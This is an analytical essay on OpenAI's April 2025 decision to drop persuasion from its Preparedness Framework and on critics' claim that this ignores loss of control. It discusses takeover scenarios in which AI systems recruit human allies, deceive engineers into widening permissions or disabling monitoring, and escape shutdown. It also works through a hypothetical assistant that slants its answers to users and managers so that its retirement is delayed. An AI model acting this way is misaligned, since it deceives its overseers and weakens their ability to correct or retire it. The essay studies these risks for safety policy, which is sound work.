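# The objection that dropping persuasion from AI safety frameworks ignores loss of control

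## What OpenAI removed in April 2025

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, publishes a policy called the Preparedness Framework. In it, OpenAI lists the AI capabilities it considers potentially catastrophic, explains how it tests for them, and commits to certain precautions if it finds them in a model. Other developers publish similar policies under other names. The general term is frontier safety framework, where "frontier" means the most capable current models.

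The first version of OpenAI's framework, dated December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four kinds of dangerous capability. Persuasion here means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, whether honestly or through manipulation, which works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. OpenAI removed persuasion in version 2, dated 15 April 2025. One group of critics replied that the company had considered only people who use a model for propaganda, and had overlooked a model that persuades people to pursue its own goals. How far that reply succeeds depends partly on what the old category covered, which is less clear than either side tends to assume.

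### From test to threshold to safeguard

A framework of this kind combines a test of what a model can do, a threshold, and the safeguards required once a model crosses it. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company then sets thresholds. For example, a model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical capability if it can meaningfully help a novice with only a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat.

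Automated tests indicate whether a new model may have reached that point. If doubt remains, OpenAI can order slower work, such as laboratory studies or probing by human experts. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request and equip it with the best supporting software they have, because they want to measure the most it can do (its capability) rather than what it tends to do unprompted (its propensity). An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at Critical, the upper threshold, also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

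OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that from that day OpenAI applied new monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, which required roughly 20 per cent more computing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had crossed the Critical threshold and that this called for stronger safeguards. A capability that OpenAI does not track has no threshold, so no test result can trigger these steps.

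### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

A dangerous capability can do its damage by different routes, and the dispute over persuasion turns on the difference between them.

Misuse is harm that a person causes by using a model as a tool, such as when a campaign worker has a model write ten thousand personal letters, each with a false polling date. A model is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a coding agent asked to repair a program might lie to an engineer to get a password, though nobody wanted it to lie or to have the password.

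Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. For example, a model might copy itself onto servers its developer cannot reach and keep running after the developer switches off the original. Misalignment doesn't always lead to loss of control. An engineer may refuse to give a misaligned agent a password, and the developer may notice the attempt and retrain the agent. Loss of control can also happen without misalignment, since a person could order a model to copy itself and then be unable to recall it.

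OpenAI drew much the same line in version 2. It separates safeguards against a malicious user, who exploits the model to cause severe harm, from safeguards against a misaligned model, which causes the harm autonomously. It adds that an outside adversary might also subvert a model into acting this way. It proposes refusals, account monitoring and checks on who gets access to guard against the user, and measures such as overseeing the model's actions and limiting its permissions to guard against the model. However, the same skill with words would help both the campaign worker and the coding agent, so a developer can't tell from a test of persuasive capability alone which of the two dangers it faces.

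### The persuasion category of version 1

The four categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) were cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI said it had looked for the minimal set of "tripwires" that any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision would have to set off, so it thought at least some of those scenarios involved persuasion.

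The persuasion category covered the risks of convincing people to change their beliefs, or to act, through model-generated content, whether a fixed text or a conversation. OpenAI measured the capability by "the level of human persuasive content that can be commoditized by the model". Strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, as in a one-to-one conversation on the doorstep or a highly polished podcast. A model could produce any persuasive content up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. The four levels were therefore defined mostly by comparison with human persuaders.

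| Level | What the model's content can match | OpenAI's rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already very common and have little impact |
| Medium | Typical human content, such as an op-ed in a reputable outlet or a talk with a randomly chosen person | Much like hiring a very cheap, moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes |
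| Critical | No human equivalent: it can convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest | A "superhuman persuasive threat", useful for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets |

OpenAI did not explain what a country-wide change agent is. Presumably it meant someone like a politician or movement leader who shifts opinion across a nation. The Critical level was far higher: content "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" contrary to their natural interest. No politician can do that, and OpenAI gave no test for recognising it. The company conceded that all its thresholds were speculative at that stage.

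OpenAI undertook to release a model only if, with safeguards in place, it rated Medium or lower in every category, and to continue developing it only if it rated High or lower in every category. In the first of OpenAI's two worked examples, the Preparedness team finds that a newly trained model has reached High for persuasion. OpenAI withholds the model until safeguards bring the rating back to Medium, tightens security so that outsiders cannot steal it, and seeks an independent audit before release.

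OpenAI could release a model rated Medium or lower, but would have had to reduce the risk of a model rated High before releasing it. The gap between the two levels, as worded, is large, because a model that writes as well as an ordinary columnist is still far from being able to sway a country.

### Whether version 1 meant misuse or misalignment

Neither the definition nor any of the four levels mentions misuse or a model with aims of its own. OpenAI described the effect of the content on its audience but didn't specify who or what would be behind it. It was more explicit about model autonomy, which it said lets people run misuse on a large scale and is a prerequisite for a model to copy itself out of the company's systems or acquire resources.

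The material around the persuasion category leans towards misuse. Scams, biased journalism and get-out-the-vote campaigns are all the work of people, and OpenAI presumably had a human user in mind when it called Critical persuasion a weapon. In the worked example, foreign disinformation groups are the likely thieves of a highly persuasive model. For all four categories, the company planned to test versions of its models specially trained for "the particular misuse vector". An illustrative scorecard, with placeholders for the figures, includes the share of users who use the model for political persuasion.

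Some passages apply at least as well to loss of control. OpenAI put its tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or secrets) under persuasion. The illustrative scorecard also includes a test of whether a model can convince employees to copy its weights, the model's numerical parameters, to a new location. Copying the weights could help a thief, but it could also help a model get away from its developer, and the test readily brings that second case to mind.

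A general clause on alignment also applied to persuasion as well as hacking. Before continuing with a model that had Critical capabilities of any kind, OpenAI wanted dependable evidence that the model would not start tasks at that level of risk unless explicitly told to. OpenAI would therefore have needed such evidence for a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their interest.

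Most of the old category's examples concern propagandists and fraudsters, so it would be wrong to describe the category as a safeguard against loss of control that OpenAI dismantled. But the threshold applied regardless of who did the persuading, and at the top level it also required evidence about the model's own conduct. That requirement stopped applying to persuasion when OpenAI removed the category from the framework.

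### Version 2 and what took the category's place

In version 2 OpenAI separated Tracked Categories from Research Categories. A Tracked Category is a capability that it measures for each deployment the framework covers, with High and Critical thresholds. There are three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A Research Category is a capability that might contribute to severe harm but does not meet the criteria for tracking, and on which the company promises further work. It listed five of these:

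- Long-range Autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of harmful actions without human direction
- Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in tests
- Autonomous Replication and Adaptation
- Undermining Safeguards
- Nuclear and Radiological

Persuasion is the only one of the four 2023 categories that appears in neither list. OpenAI kept tracking cybersecurity and the biological and chemical parts of the weapons category, but moved nuclear and radiological threats to research. It also divided model autonomy between the two lists. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not kept persuasion even as a research topic. OpenAI's stated reason was that the risks of persuasion did not fit its criteria for inclusion.

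In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in three other ways, and it did not claim that persuasion was harmless. The Model Spec, its public statement of how it wants its models to behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. Its usage policy restricts using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. Its staff also investigate misuse, looking for influence operations (organised, covert attempts to sway a public) and disrupting them. In the framework itself, OpenAI added that it would keep studying its models' persuasive and relational capabilities, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. As examples, it cited its part in C2PA, a body that works on the provenance of digital content, and its support for state legislation on the subject in Florida and California.

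These measures differ from the old category in when they apply and what they can stop. An investigation of an influence operation begins after people have started using the model. The Model Spec applies to the model's own behaviour, not only to customers, but it describes an aim. When OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026, it put honesty and human agency among five core values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, and acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text. Neither document requires the company to measure how persuasive a model is and hold it back above a certain level. Research on persuasion may well continue, but under version 2 no finding from it would trigger the framework's safeguards.

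The removal still appears to be in effect in December 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, but it does not seem to have published a new version. Its system card for GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, contains ratings in the same three Tracked Categories.

### The first reactions

The day after the release, Goldman and Kahn (2025) gathered responses in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, an article for *Fortune*. They presented the change as a matter of elections and propaganda, reporting that OpenAI would stop assessing its models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, and so perhaps help to swing a vote.

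The people who commented on persuasion mostly stayed within or close to that frame. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a question for society and regulators, and wondered how this would work out in politics. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that offers tools against AI-manipulated content, called the downgrading a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive, and suspected that the company cared more about revenue than the effect on society. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution and two other policy institutes, argued that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI, and to people in authoritarian states. Goldman and Kahn also mentioned a similar complaint from some members of the European Parliament, who feared that a draft code of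 practice under the EU's AI Act had made tests for disinformation voluntary.

One researcher, who spoke anonymously because his employer had not authorised him to comment, defended OpenAI. He thought it was reasonable to handle disinformation and other malicious persuasion through terms of service. He added that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a more amorphous risk than help with a chemical attack or a cyberattack.

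The article mentioned loss of control, but not in connection with persuasion. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, accused the companies of racing to build uncontrollable AI. He was criticizing a separate provision that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. None of the critics Goldman and Kahn quoted suggested that a misaligned model might do the persuading.

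That possibility changes which of OpenAI's substitutes are relevant. A ban on political campaigning lets OpenAI close the account of the campaign worker with his ten thousand letters, but it doesn't address the coding agent that lies to an engineer to get a password. That might happen inside OpenAI, months before customers have accounts that the company could close.

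## The critics' case that a model may persuade for its own ends

Zvi Mowshowitz discussed this possibility in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted some of OpenAI's changes, such as moving nuclear and radiological threats to the research list. The change he was "definitely not okay with" was dropping persuasion. He had thought the category was one of the best things in version 1, and he considered its absence from other developers' frameworks a flaw.

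Talk of a misaligned model's own ends is shorthand. The model needn't have feelings or a plan it could put into words.

### Mowshowitz's criticism

The argument starts at the Critical level, the top of the old scale. Mowshowitz reasoned that if a developer lets people talk to a model that persuasive, the model can presumably convince them of "whatever it wants", within some limits. It could convince them that it isn't Critical in persuasion, and it might do the same with other AI systems.

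In this scenario the model supplies both the aim and the words, and the user is the one whose belief changes, with no human propagandist involved. Testers also find it harder to protect their own judgement when they examine persuasion than when they examine knowledge of chemistry, because the model could persuade them and the executives who read their reports. Mowshowitz mentions this only in passing, but it is perhaps his best reason for measuring the capability early, while testers can still trust their own judgement.

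He complained that "OpenAI's concerns about persuasion are mundane and reversible," and he took this to be why the framework left them out. By "mundane" he seems to mean the sort of harm that propaganda and fraud already do, and by "reversible" that people can notice the harm and correct it. He expected that the danger would eventually be neither mundane nor reversible, partly because people who have been persuaded may not want anyone to change their minds back.

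He agreed with OpenAI that society has to deal with much of the problem, and that work on persuasion at the Medium level belongs elsewhere in the company. But he thought no society-wide response could cope with a Critical model, even with advance warning, and that OpenAI should not leave even a High one to others. In his view, a preparedness framework exists so that a developer can track a danger long before it becomes a problem.

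Mowshowitz's wider objection was that OpenAI now defends only against dangers it can name, measure and trace to a specific harm. Version 1 also provided for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet identified, whereas under version 2 OpenAI would revise the framework once it had identified them. He considered that approach hopeless against a system more intelligent than the people trying to anticipate it. He was also uneasy about sorting risks into malicious users and misaligned models, since mistakes and interactions among several AI systems fit neither category. Moving persuasion from one category to the other therefore probably wouldn't satisfy him.

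Mowshowitz makes this argument about misalignment briefly, without explaining why a model would try to persuade anyone or what it would gain. He also assumes a level of persuasive skill that OpenAI itself described as superhuman, so anyone who doubts that a system will reach it can dismiss the argument. A less demanding version would assume only that a model can persuade a few people in the right positions.

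The critics whom Goldman and Kahn quoted objected to the removal because of what persuasive models might do to society, and did not mention misaligned models. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) argue more generally, in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, that researchers have neglected persuasion by misaligned AI because safety specialists concentrate on technical sabotage and social scientists on matters such as elections.

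### The argument step by step

Mowshowitz did not put his objection in numbered form. With the missing steps filled in from older writing on AI risk, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A misaligned model that has few means of acting directly can act through people.
2. Persuasion is how it gets them to act.
3. A developer that asks only what human propagandists could do with its models will not test for this.
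4. A frontier safety framework ought to provide for routes to loss of control, including ones that nobody has yet observed.
5. So OpenAI, which removed persuasion for reasons that concern propagandists, has left a route to loss of control unwatched.

Whether a misaligned model could act through people, and whether it would use persuasion to do so, are empirical questions whose answers depend partly on what the model can do on its own. A model confined to a chat window can affect the world only through what its readers do. An agent with an email account, a payment card and permission to alter code can do much more without anyone's help. That may weaken the critics' case by reducing the agent's need to persuade people, but the email account also lets it reach many more of them.

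Whether a model that acts through people does so by persuasion depends on how broadly the word is defined. If persuasion covers every way of changing what people do by communicating with them, the claim is true by definition, and offering a freelancer fifty pounds to run an errand counts. But tests of persuasive writing don't measure whether a model has money to offer. If persuasion means only skill at changing minds, which developers can test, the claim is more informative but less certain, because a model may be able to get its way by offering money or making an ordinary-looking request. The critics' case requires persuasive skill to make a real difference to how often people go along with a model.

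The premise about propagandists partly concerns how tests are designed. Someone worried about propaganda might measure how far a written message shifts strangers' opinions on a political question, while someone worried about a misaligned model would want to test whether it can persuade one engineer who works with it every day. The same model might do well on one test and badly on the other. Version 1's levels did not specify who did the persuading, so it was somewhat less open to this criticism than the critics' wording suggests.

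The objection also makes a claim about what OpenAI had in mind, and that claim is somewhat overstated. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework did provide for misaligned models, and the passage Mowshowitz quotes shows that the persuasion research promised there extends to emotional well-being. But OpenAI's stated reasons for dropping persuasion don't address a misaligned model that uses persuasion as its means.

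Experiments can't settle what a framework should cover. In version 1, OpenAI said that its framework was about catastrophic risk, which it defined to include existential risk. With that scope, a capability that might help to end human control deserves watching even if nobody can yet say exactly how it would. Version 2 is narrower because it starts from threat models, so a capability gets a threshold only after someone has worked out how it could lead to harm. One could accept that a misaligned model might well persuade people and still think OpenAI is right to leave persuasion out until someone describes that path to harm and a way to measure it.

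The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that nothing else OpenAI tracks would catch such a model. If tests of hacking or self-improvement would expose it first, OpenAI is still monitoring this route, even without a persuasion category.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that an AI system might gain power through persuasion is much older than the Preparedness Framework. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it an influential form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asks which abilities would matter most to an AI system trying to take control of the world. He calls these abilities superpowers, and a reading group's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, lists six: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation would help the system escape human control, gain support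 and encourage courses of action that suited it.

Bostrom's list partly supports the critics, because it treats influence over people as a strategic asset on a level with hacking. It gives less support to their claim that a model would get its way through persuasion. A model could also use hacking to escape control and steal hardware and money, or use economic skills to earn the money instead. A system good at AI research might also build its own social skills. In that case, a developer that tracked AI self-improvement would have a warning before the model became persuasive.

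Bostrom was writing about superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to make the case without assuming superintelligence in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He had noticed that people who hear about dangerous AI instinctively picture humans misusing it, which is close to the charge that critics later made against OpenAI. He asked readers to suppose that many AI systems with roughly human abilities were coordinating to overthrow humanity, and to set aside how this came about. He estimated that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each.

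To the objection that people could switch the servers off, Karnofsky answered that the systems might get hold of property and servers that were safe from shutdown. One way to do this, he said, was to recruit human allies who would rent them on the systems' behalf. Persuasion matters in his account because systems without bodies can use it to get people to act for them in person.

His list of ways to win such allies, however, goes well beyond argument. It includes manipulation and deception, but also threats and genuine promises of better treatment once the AI systems are in charge. He also described ways for them to gain a safe base without a human accomplice. He presented all these details as speculative. His main point was that a huge population of capable, coordinated AI systems would be dangerous whatever methods it used. The essay therefore gives good support to the claim that AI systems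 could act through people, but rather little to the claim that they would have to be unusually persuasive to do so.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) told companies what to test, which neither Bostrom nor Karnofsky had done. Their paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, appeared seven months before version 1. Two of its 21 authors worked at OpenAI, and others worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The paper listed nine dangerous capabilities, without claiming that the list was complete. One was persuasion and manipulation, which included convincing people to do things they would not otherwise do, even unethical things. Deception and political strategy were separate entries.

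Their advice on using the list is that a developer should look at everything a model can do and ask whether that would be enough for extreme harm, "assuming misuse and/or misalignment". If it would, the developer should treat the model as highly dangerous and deploy it only with very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance about the model's own behaviour. A developer that follows this rule can't drop a capability from its safety framework merely because users are unlikely to do great harm with it. It also has to ask whether a misaligned model could use that capability to cause extreme harm.

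Even so, the rule doesn't prove the critics right. The harm has to be extreme, by which Shevlane and colleagues meant something like tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments. They thought the riskiest cases would combine several capabilities, so persuasion alone might not be enough. Their example of a capability that would help a misaligned model evade oversight was situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested. They classed persuasion instead with hacking and weapons, as a means of exerting influence or threatening security.

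They also distinguished capability tests from what they called alignment evaluations, which test whether a model seeks power, resists shutdown, or pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it. A high persuasion score would not show whether a model does any of these things.

Shevlane and colleagues left out risks that depend mostly on wider social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. This exclusion helps the critics. The effect of propaganda on an election is partly such a risk, but whether a model can win over one engineer depends much more on the model and the engineer, so a developer could hope to learn something about it in advance.

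### Allies, resources and continued deployment

People could help a misaligned model in at least three ways: by acting for it, supplying it with resources, or keeping it in service. Their motives for agreeing, and how much persuading they need, differ in each case.

A human ally can do things a model can't, such as sign a lease, hold office or vote at a meeting. In a company or a ministry, a person also has to approve most of what matters. Anyone with a little authority, or just a credit card, could help. Some might agree because they want what the model offers. For example, someone who expects AI systems to end up in charge anyway might think it prudent to accept a promise of better treatment later, as Karnofsky describes. Others might agree on principle. Karnofsky felt obliged to answer readers who asked whether it would be so bad if AI systems won, given that they may have rights too.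 Many people would probably help without thinking of themselves as allies, because what they had agreed to do looked harmless.

Knowing allies seem the hardest of these people to win over. Someone who sides with a model against their employer risks their job and perhaps prison, and no court will enforce the model's promises to them. They can also change their mind and tell someone. But a model that talks to a great many people could still find allies if almost all of them refused. If a service had 500 million users and one in a million was willing, that would be 500 people. It is unclear whether the model could work with them without its developer noticing.

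Resources here means mainly money and computing power. A model runs on other people's machines and can't own a server or open a bank account in its own name. Investors, finance directors and the staff who allocate computing time inside a developer could supply these resources, and they would do so because they expect a return. Karnofsky imagines AI systems giving their allies valuable inventions and advice on making money. Inside a company, no such bargain is necessary, because a research manager who thinks a model's project is going well will give it more machines, as she would for a promising colleague.

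Persuasion for resources is hard to tell from normal business. Developers give models more computing power because the models' work is worth it, which can happen without anyone being misled. The critics' worry applies only if the model has distorted a manager's view of what the work is worth or what the computing power is for. A model also has more alternatives to persuasion when it seeks resources than when it seeks other things. In their entry on self-proliferation, Shevlane and colleagues describe a model that earns its own revenue and spends it on cloud computing. A model that could do that would have less need to persuade people to give it computing power.

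Product managers and executives decide whether to keep running a model, retrain it or retire it, and users can put pressure on them. They may keep it for ordinary reasons, because users are accustomed to it or fond of it and managers don't want to lose customers. Nobody has to break the law, betray an employer or even believe that they are helping the model. A moderately persuasive model might therefore persuade people to keep it in deployment long before it could recruit a knowing accomplice. But staying in deployment is less closely linked to catastrophe than recruiting an accomplice, since most models that stay in service a few months too long will do no great harm.

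### A model due for replacement

Suppose a developer plans to retire an assistant in March. The developer has found that the assistant sometimes reports unfinished tasks as finished, and has trained a successor that does this much less. The assistant is popular. Accountants have built their monthly routines around it, and a retired man talks to it most evenings.

Some of these users ask the assistant what it thinks of the change. In a real case, Mowshowitz asked o3, an OpenAI model, about the company's case for dropping persuasion, and o3 recommended bringing it back at least as a research category. In the example, the assistant slants its answers. It says a lot to the accountants about the routines they will have to rebuild and little about the fault. It mostly tells the retired man that the successor won't know him. Everything it tells them may be true. The accountants and the retired man,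 who doesn't want to lose his evening conversations, write to the developer to complain.

The product manager, whose bonus depends on how many customers renew, reads the letters. She also uses the assistant in her own work and likes it, so when she asks it for help with the decision, she hears the same emphasis the customers heard. She requests a delay until June. Her director has no strong view and a delay causes him little trouble, so he agrees. In June he grants another delay, because by then more people depend on the assistant, the objections to retiring it are stronger than in March, and everyone works around the fault.

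Two delays do not amount to loss of control, because the director could still retire the assistant that afternoon. Control would be lost if the people responsible would no longer act on the fault, whatever the evidence. They could still shut the assistant down, but nobody could rely on them to do so.

The story does not require a misaligned model either. Users may protest at losing a good product without any encouragement from it. In an intermediate case, a developer trains a model on its users' approval and so teaches it to say whatever keeps them attached. Such a model might argue against its own retirement without having anything like a plan to survive. One way to tell these cases apart would be to give the assistant the same evidence about another model in the same position and ask whether that model should be retired. If the assistant were readier to retire the other model than itself,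 the developer would have grounds for suspicion, though the users' own fondness might still explain most of the letters.

The example raises a problem for the critics about where to set the threshold. The assistant only has to win over a few people who already like it, which takes far less persuasive ability than version 1's High level, a model that could sway a country. A developer could have kept the old category, tested conscientiously, found the assistant well below High and released it. If the developer instead lowered the threshold enough to catch a model that can persuade well-disposed customers to write a letter, most chatbots would probably cross it, and the test wouldn't help anyone decide which models to hold back.

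## OpenAI's reasons for leaving persuasion out

OpenAI explained its decision to drop persuasion in one sentence of version 2 of its framework. It wrote that it had focused on risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It didn't say which of the criteria they fail. The difficulty of finding a useful threshold supports the decision, although OpenAI didn't mention it at the time.

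To judge the decision, readers therefore have to apply the criteria to persuasion themselves. The result depends a good deal on whether the persuader is a misaligned model or a person using a model.

### The five criteria

OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets all of these conditions:

1. Plausible: one can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI enables a severe harm.
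2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. Severe: a plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome without frontier AI, using tools such as those of 2021, at that scale, at that cost or as that kind of actor.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm at once, or it is bound to follow because no feasible remedy exists.

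OpenAI deliberately set a high threshold for severe harm, defining it as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It wanted the worst risks to get attention in proportion to their size, and said that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Meta's Frontier AI Framework had partly informed the criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz traces the fifth criterion to Meta and recalls attacking it when Meta proposed it. He could find no other technical ground for excluding persuasion. His guess is reasonable, but OpenAI's own sentence refers to the definition of severe harm, which points at least as much to the third criterion.

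Nothing in the list limits the framework to misuse. OpenAI's thresholds cover both what a model might help someone do and what it might do on its own, and another footnote allows for safeguards against harms that have never happened. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman credited version 2 with giving prominence to misalignment during internal deployment. He thought this was much better than version 1's one sentence on alignment, but he found the proposed safeguards inadequate. However, OpenAI doesn't mention misaligned models when explaining its decision on persuasion.

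### A fuller defence, reconstructed

OpenAI has not published a longer defence, but one can reconstruct it from the rest of the framework. It would start with the downsides of holding a model back. OpenAI believes that only a limited number of capabilities could pose new risks of severe harm, and it reserves its strictest precautions for those. If the framework covered every worrying ability, it would produce frequent warnings, and staff might come to treat them as routine.

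Persuasion is also unusually hard to separate from usefulness. A developer can train a model to refuse a fairly narrow range of requests about pathogens without restricting the rest of biology, but persuasion has no such range, since a maths tutor, a doctor's leaflet about vaccination and a tenant's letter to a landlord all depend on it. On this view, it makes more sense to restrict what people may use the model for and to train it to behave honestly, which is roughly the purpose of OpenAI's usage policy and Model Spec. If one developer withheld a fluent model, propagandists could also use another developer's.

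The same defence could extend to misaligned models. It would hold that persuasiveness is harmless unless a model has harmful goals, and that a model with such goals is dangerous whatever its skills. Developers should therefore look for harmful goals and limit what the model can access, and needn't worry separately about how persuasive it is.

That last step would apply equally to hacking, since an expert hacker with no bad ends is harmless too. Yet OpenAI tracks hacking, and at the High level it requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. It evidently thinks that some capabilities make misalignment more dangerous and deserve their own test. The defence therefore needs another reason to treat persuasion differently from hacking, and the five criteria are the natural place to look for one.

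### Propaganda by human users

If a government used a model to write propaganda, the result could be mass death. Reports of invented atrocities might lead one community to attack another, or false advice during an epidemic might keep people from treatment. Thousands of people would have to make their own decisions before that happened, but the risk is plausible in OpenAI's sense because one can identify a causal pathway.

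It is less clear whether anyone can measure the risk from persuasion. Linch (2026) writes in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, that we understand AI persuasion substantially worse than AI's cybersecurity or mathematical abilities. Even an exact measure of how far a message shifts opinion would be little help in predicting whether it leads to a riot.

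Most election propaganda doesn't meet OpenAI's severity criterion, which counts deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. A party that wins office by deceit may seriously damage a democracy without killing anyone, and the economic cost could be hard to establish. In version 1 of its framework, OpenAI justified the High level for persuasion on the grounds that such a model could dramatically affect elections. Under the definition in version 2, election propaganda would count only if it led to large-scale violence or some comparable disaster.

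Propaganda probably meets OpenAI's criterion that an outcome be new, even though governments ran propaganda long before 2021. OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if frontier AI brings it within reach of a different kind of actor or makes it far cheaper. In 2021, a group of ten people could not hold a separate conversation with each of ten million voters, but frontier AI could make that possible.

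The fifth criterion concerns whether people can still prevent the harm after the outcome occurs. Once a terrorist has released a dangerous new pathogen, there may be little anyone can do to prevent the deaths. If a campaign convinces a million people of a falsehood, the harm depends on what they do next, and opponents, journalists and courts can respond in the meantime. Most propaganda leaves time for such a response, though a lie published on the eve of a vote may not.

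OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets all five criteria, and propaganda usually fails at least two. OpenAI was therefore justified, by its own rules, in not tracking persuasion as a tool for propagandists. Someone could still object to the rules, for instance because they give no weight to democracy as such, but that objection is separate from the one about loss of control.

### The same test for a misaligned model

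A model with an aim of its own could talk an engineer into widening its permissions, use them to escape its developer's control, and do great harm later. This pathway is longer and more speculative than the one from propaganda to a riot, and a sceptic might say that it is purely hypothetical.

However, OpenAI accepted something similar when it decided to track AI self-improvement. It described the risk as a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that would be difficult to follow, with severe harms that it called hard to predict. Under cybersecurity, it also worried that a model able to get past sandboxing (confinement to an isolated computing environment) or monitoring might leave OpenAI unable to track and reduce all the other risks. A model that persuaded staff to switch off the monitoring would put the company in the same position.

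OpenAI could answer that the comparison with self-improvement is unfair. Rapid progress might outpace human oversight even if the model were trying to be helpful, whereas the persuasion pathway requires a model that is misaligned as well as persuasive. That extra requirement makes the persuasion pathway less likely. But hacking past a monitor also usually requires a model that is trying to do it, and OpenAI counts such hacking as a reason for tracking cybersecurity.

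Whether persuasion can be measured remains doubtful, for partly different reasons. A test with a few engineers is easier to run than one with an electorate, but an afternoon in a laboratory may reveal little about how an assistant influences someone who has worked with it for a year. OpenAI can't demand perfect measurement, since its *How we measure alignment* explains that the company relies on proxies because it cannot put a model in every possible situation.

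Considering loss of control changes the assessment of severity. Persuading one engineer directly hurts hardly anyone, but OpenAI treats the loss of control that might follow as a catastrophe. One of its reasons for the Critical threshold on self-improvement is the risk to human control of the system. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman cite continued human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

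Altman had made a similar distinction in a Politico podcast, according to *Ο Σαμ Άλτμαν επιμένει να πάρουμε το ρίσκο με την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, an article on the Greek news site Dnews. He said the world would have to accept some bad things in return for the benefits of AI, and that he wouldn't agree to a bargain that promised no misuse, no fraud and no big cyberattacks. But he did not accept truly catastrophic risks, among which he included serious loss of control. He was talking about AI regulation in general, so it would be a stretch to read this as a comment on the persuasion category. Still, his position fits the decision to leave persuasion out only if persuasion means propaganda and fraud, and does not include a model persuading people to let it escape human control.

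The model is also more plausibly a new kind of threat than the propagandist is. OpenAI's criterion takes account of who the actor is, and in 2021 no AI system could have pursued its own ends by talking insiders into betraying their employers, though spies and swindlers have always done this.

Persuasion by a misaligned model thus meets the severity criterion, which persuasion by a human propagandist probably fails, but whether it can be measured is about as doubtful. OpenAI's reason for rejecting persuasion doesn't apply to the critics' case if the reason was that the danger wasn't severe enough, but it may well apply if the reason was that nobody could measure the danger properly.

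Difficulty measuring persuasion would not explain why it is also missing from the Research Categories, since a capability needn't meet the five criteria to be listed there. OpenAI gives two typical reasons for listing one. Either researchers need to do more work before they can measure it rigorously, or it isn't dangerous in itself but could, as it advances, undermine the safeguards against tracked risks. Both reasons fit the critics' worry about persuasion fairly well. Listing a capability also places only modest obligations on OpenAI, which undertakes to develop the threat model and better tests, publish summaries where feasible, and have the Safety Advisory Group consider the results.

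The most likely defence, again a reconstruction, is that OpenAI already counted a model deceiving its overseers under another Research Category, Undermining Safeguards, and saw no need for a second entry. It may be right, but it never said so when explaining what had happened to persuasion.

### Whether people would undo the harm

The fifth criterion causes the sharpest disagreement. OpenAI's reasoning seems to be that a developer need not hold back a model over a harm that people can notice and fix after release. Mowshowitz accepts much of this. When he asked o3 about the criterion, it replied that the criterion looked "engineered rather than principled", which he thought partly unfair. He says that if people can cope with a harm after it starts, that is a good reason to leave it out of the framework.

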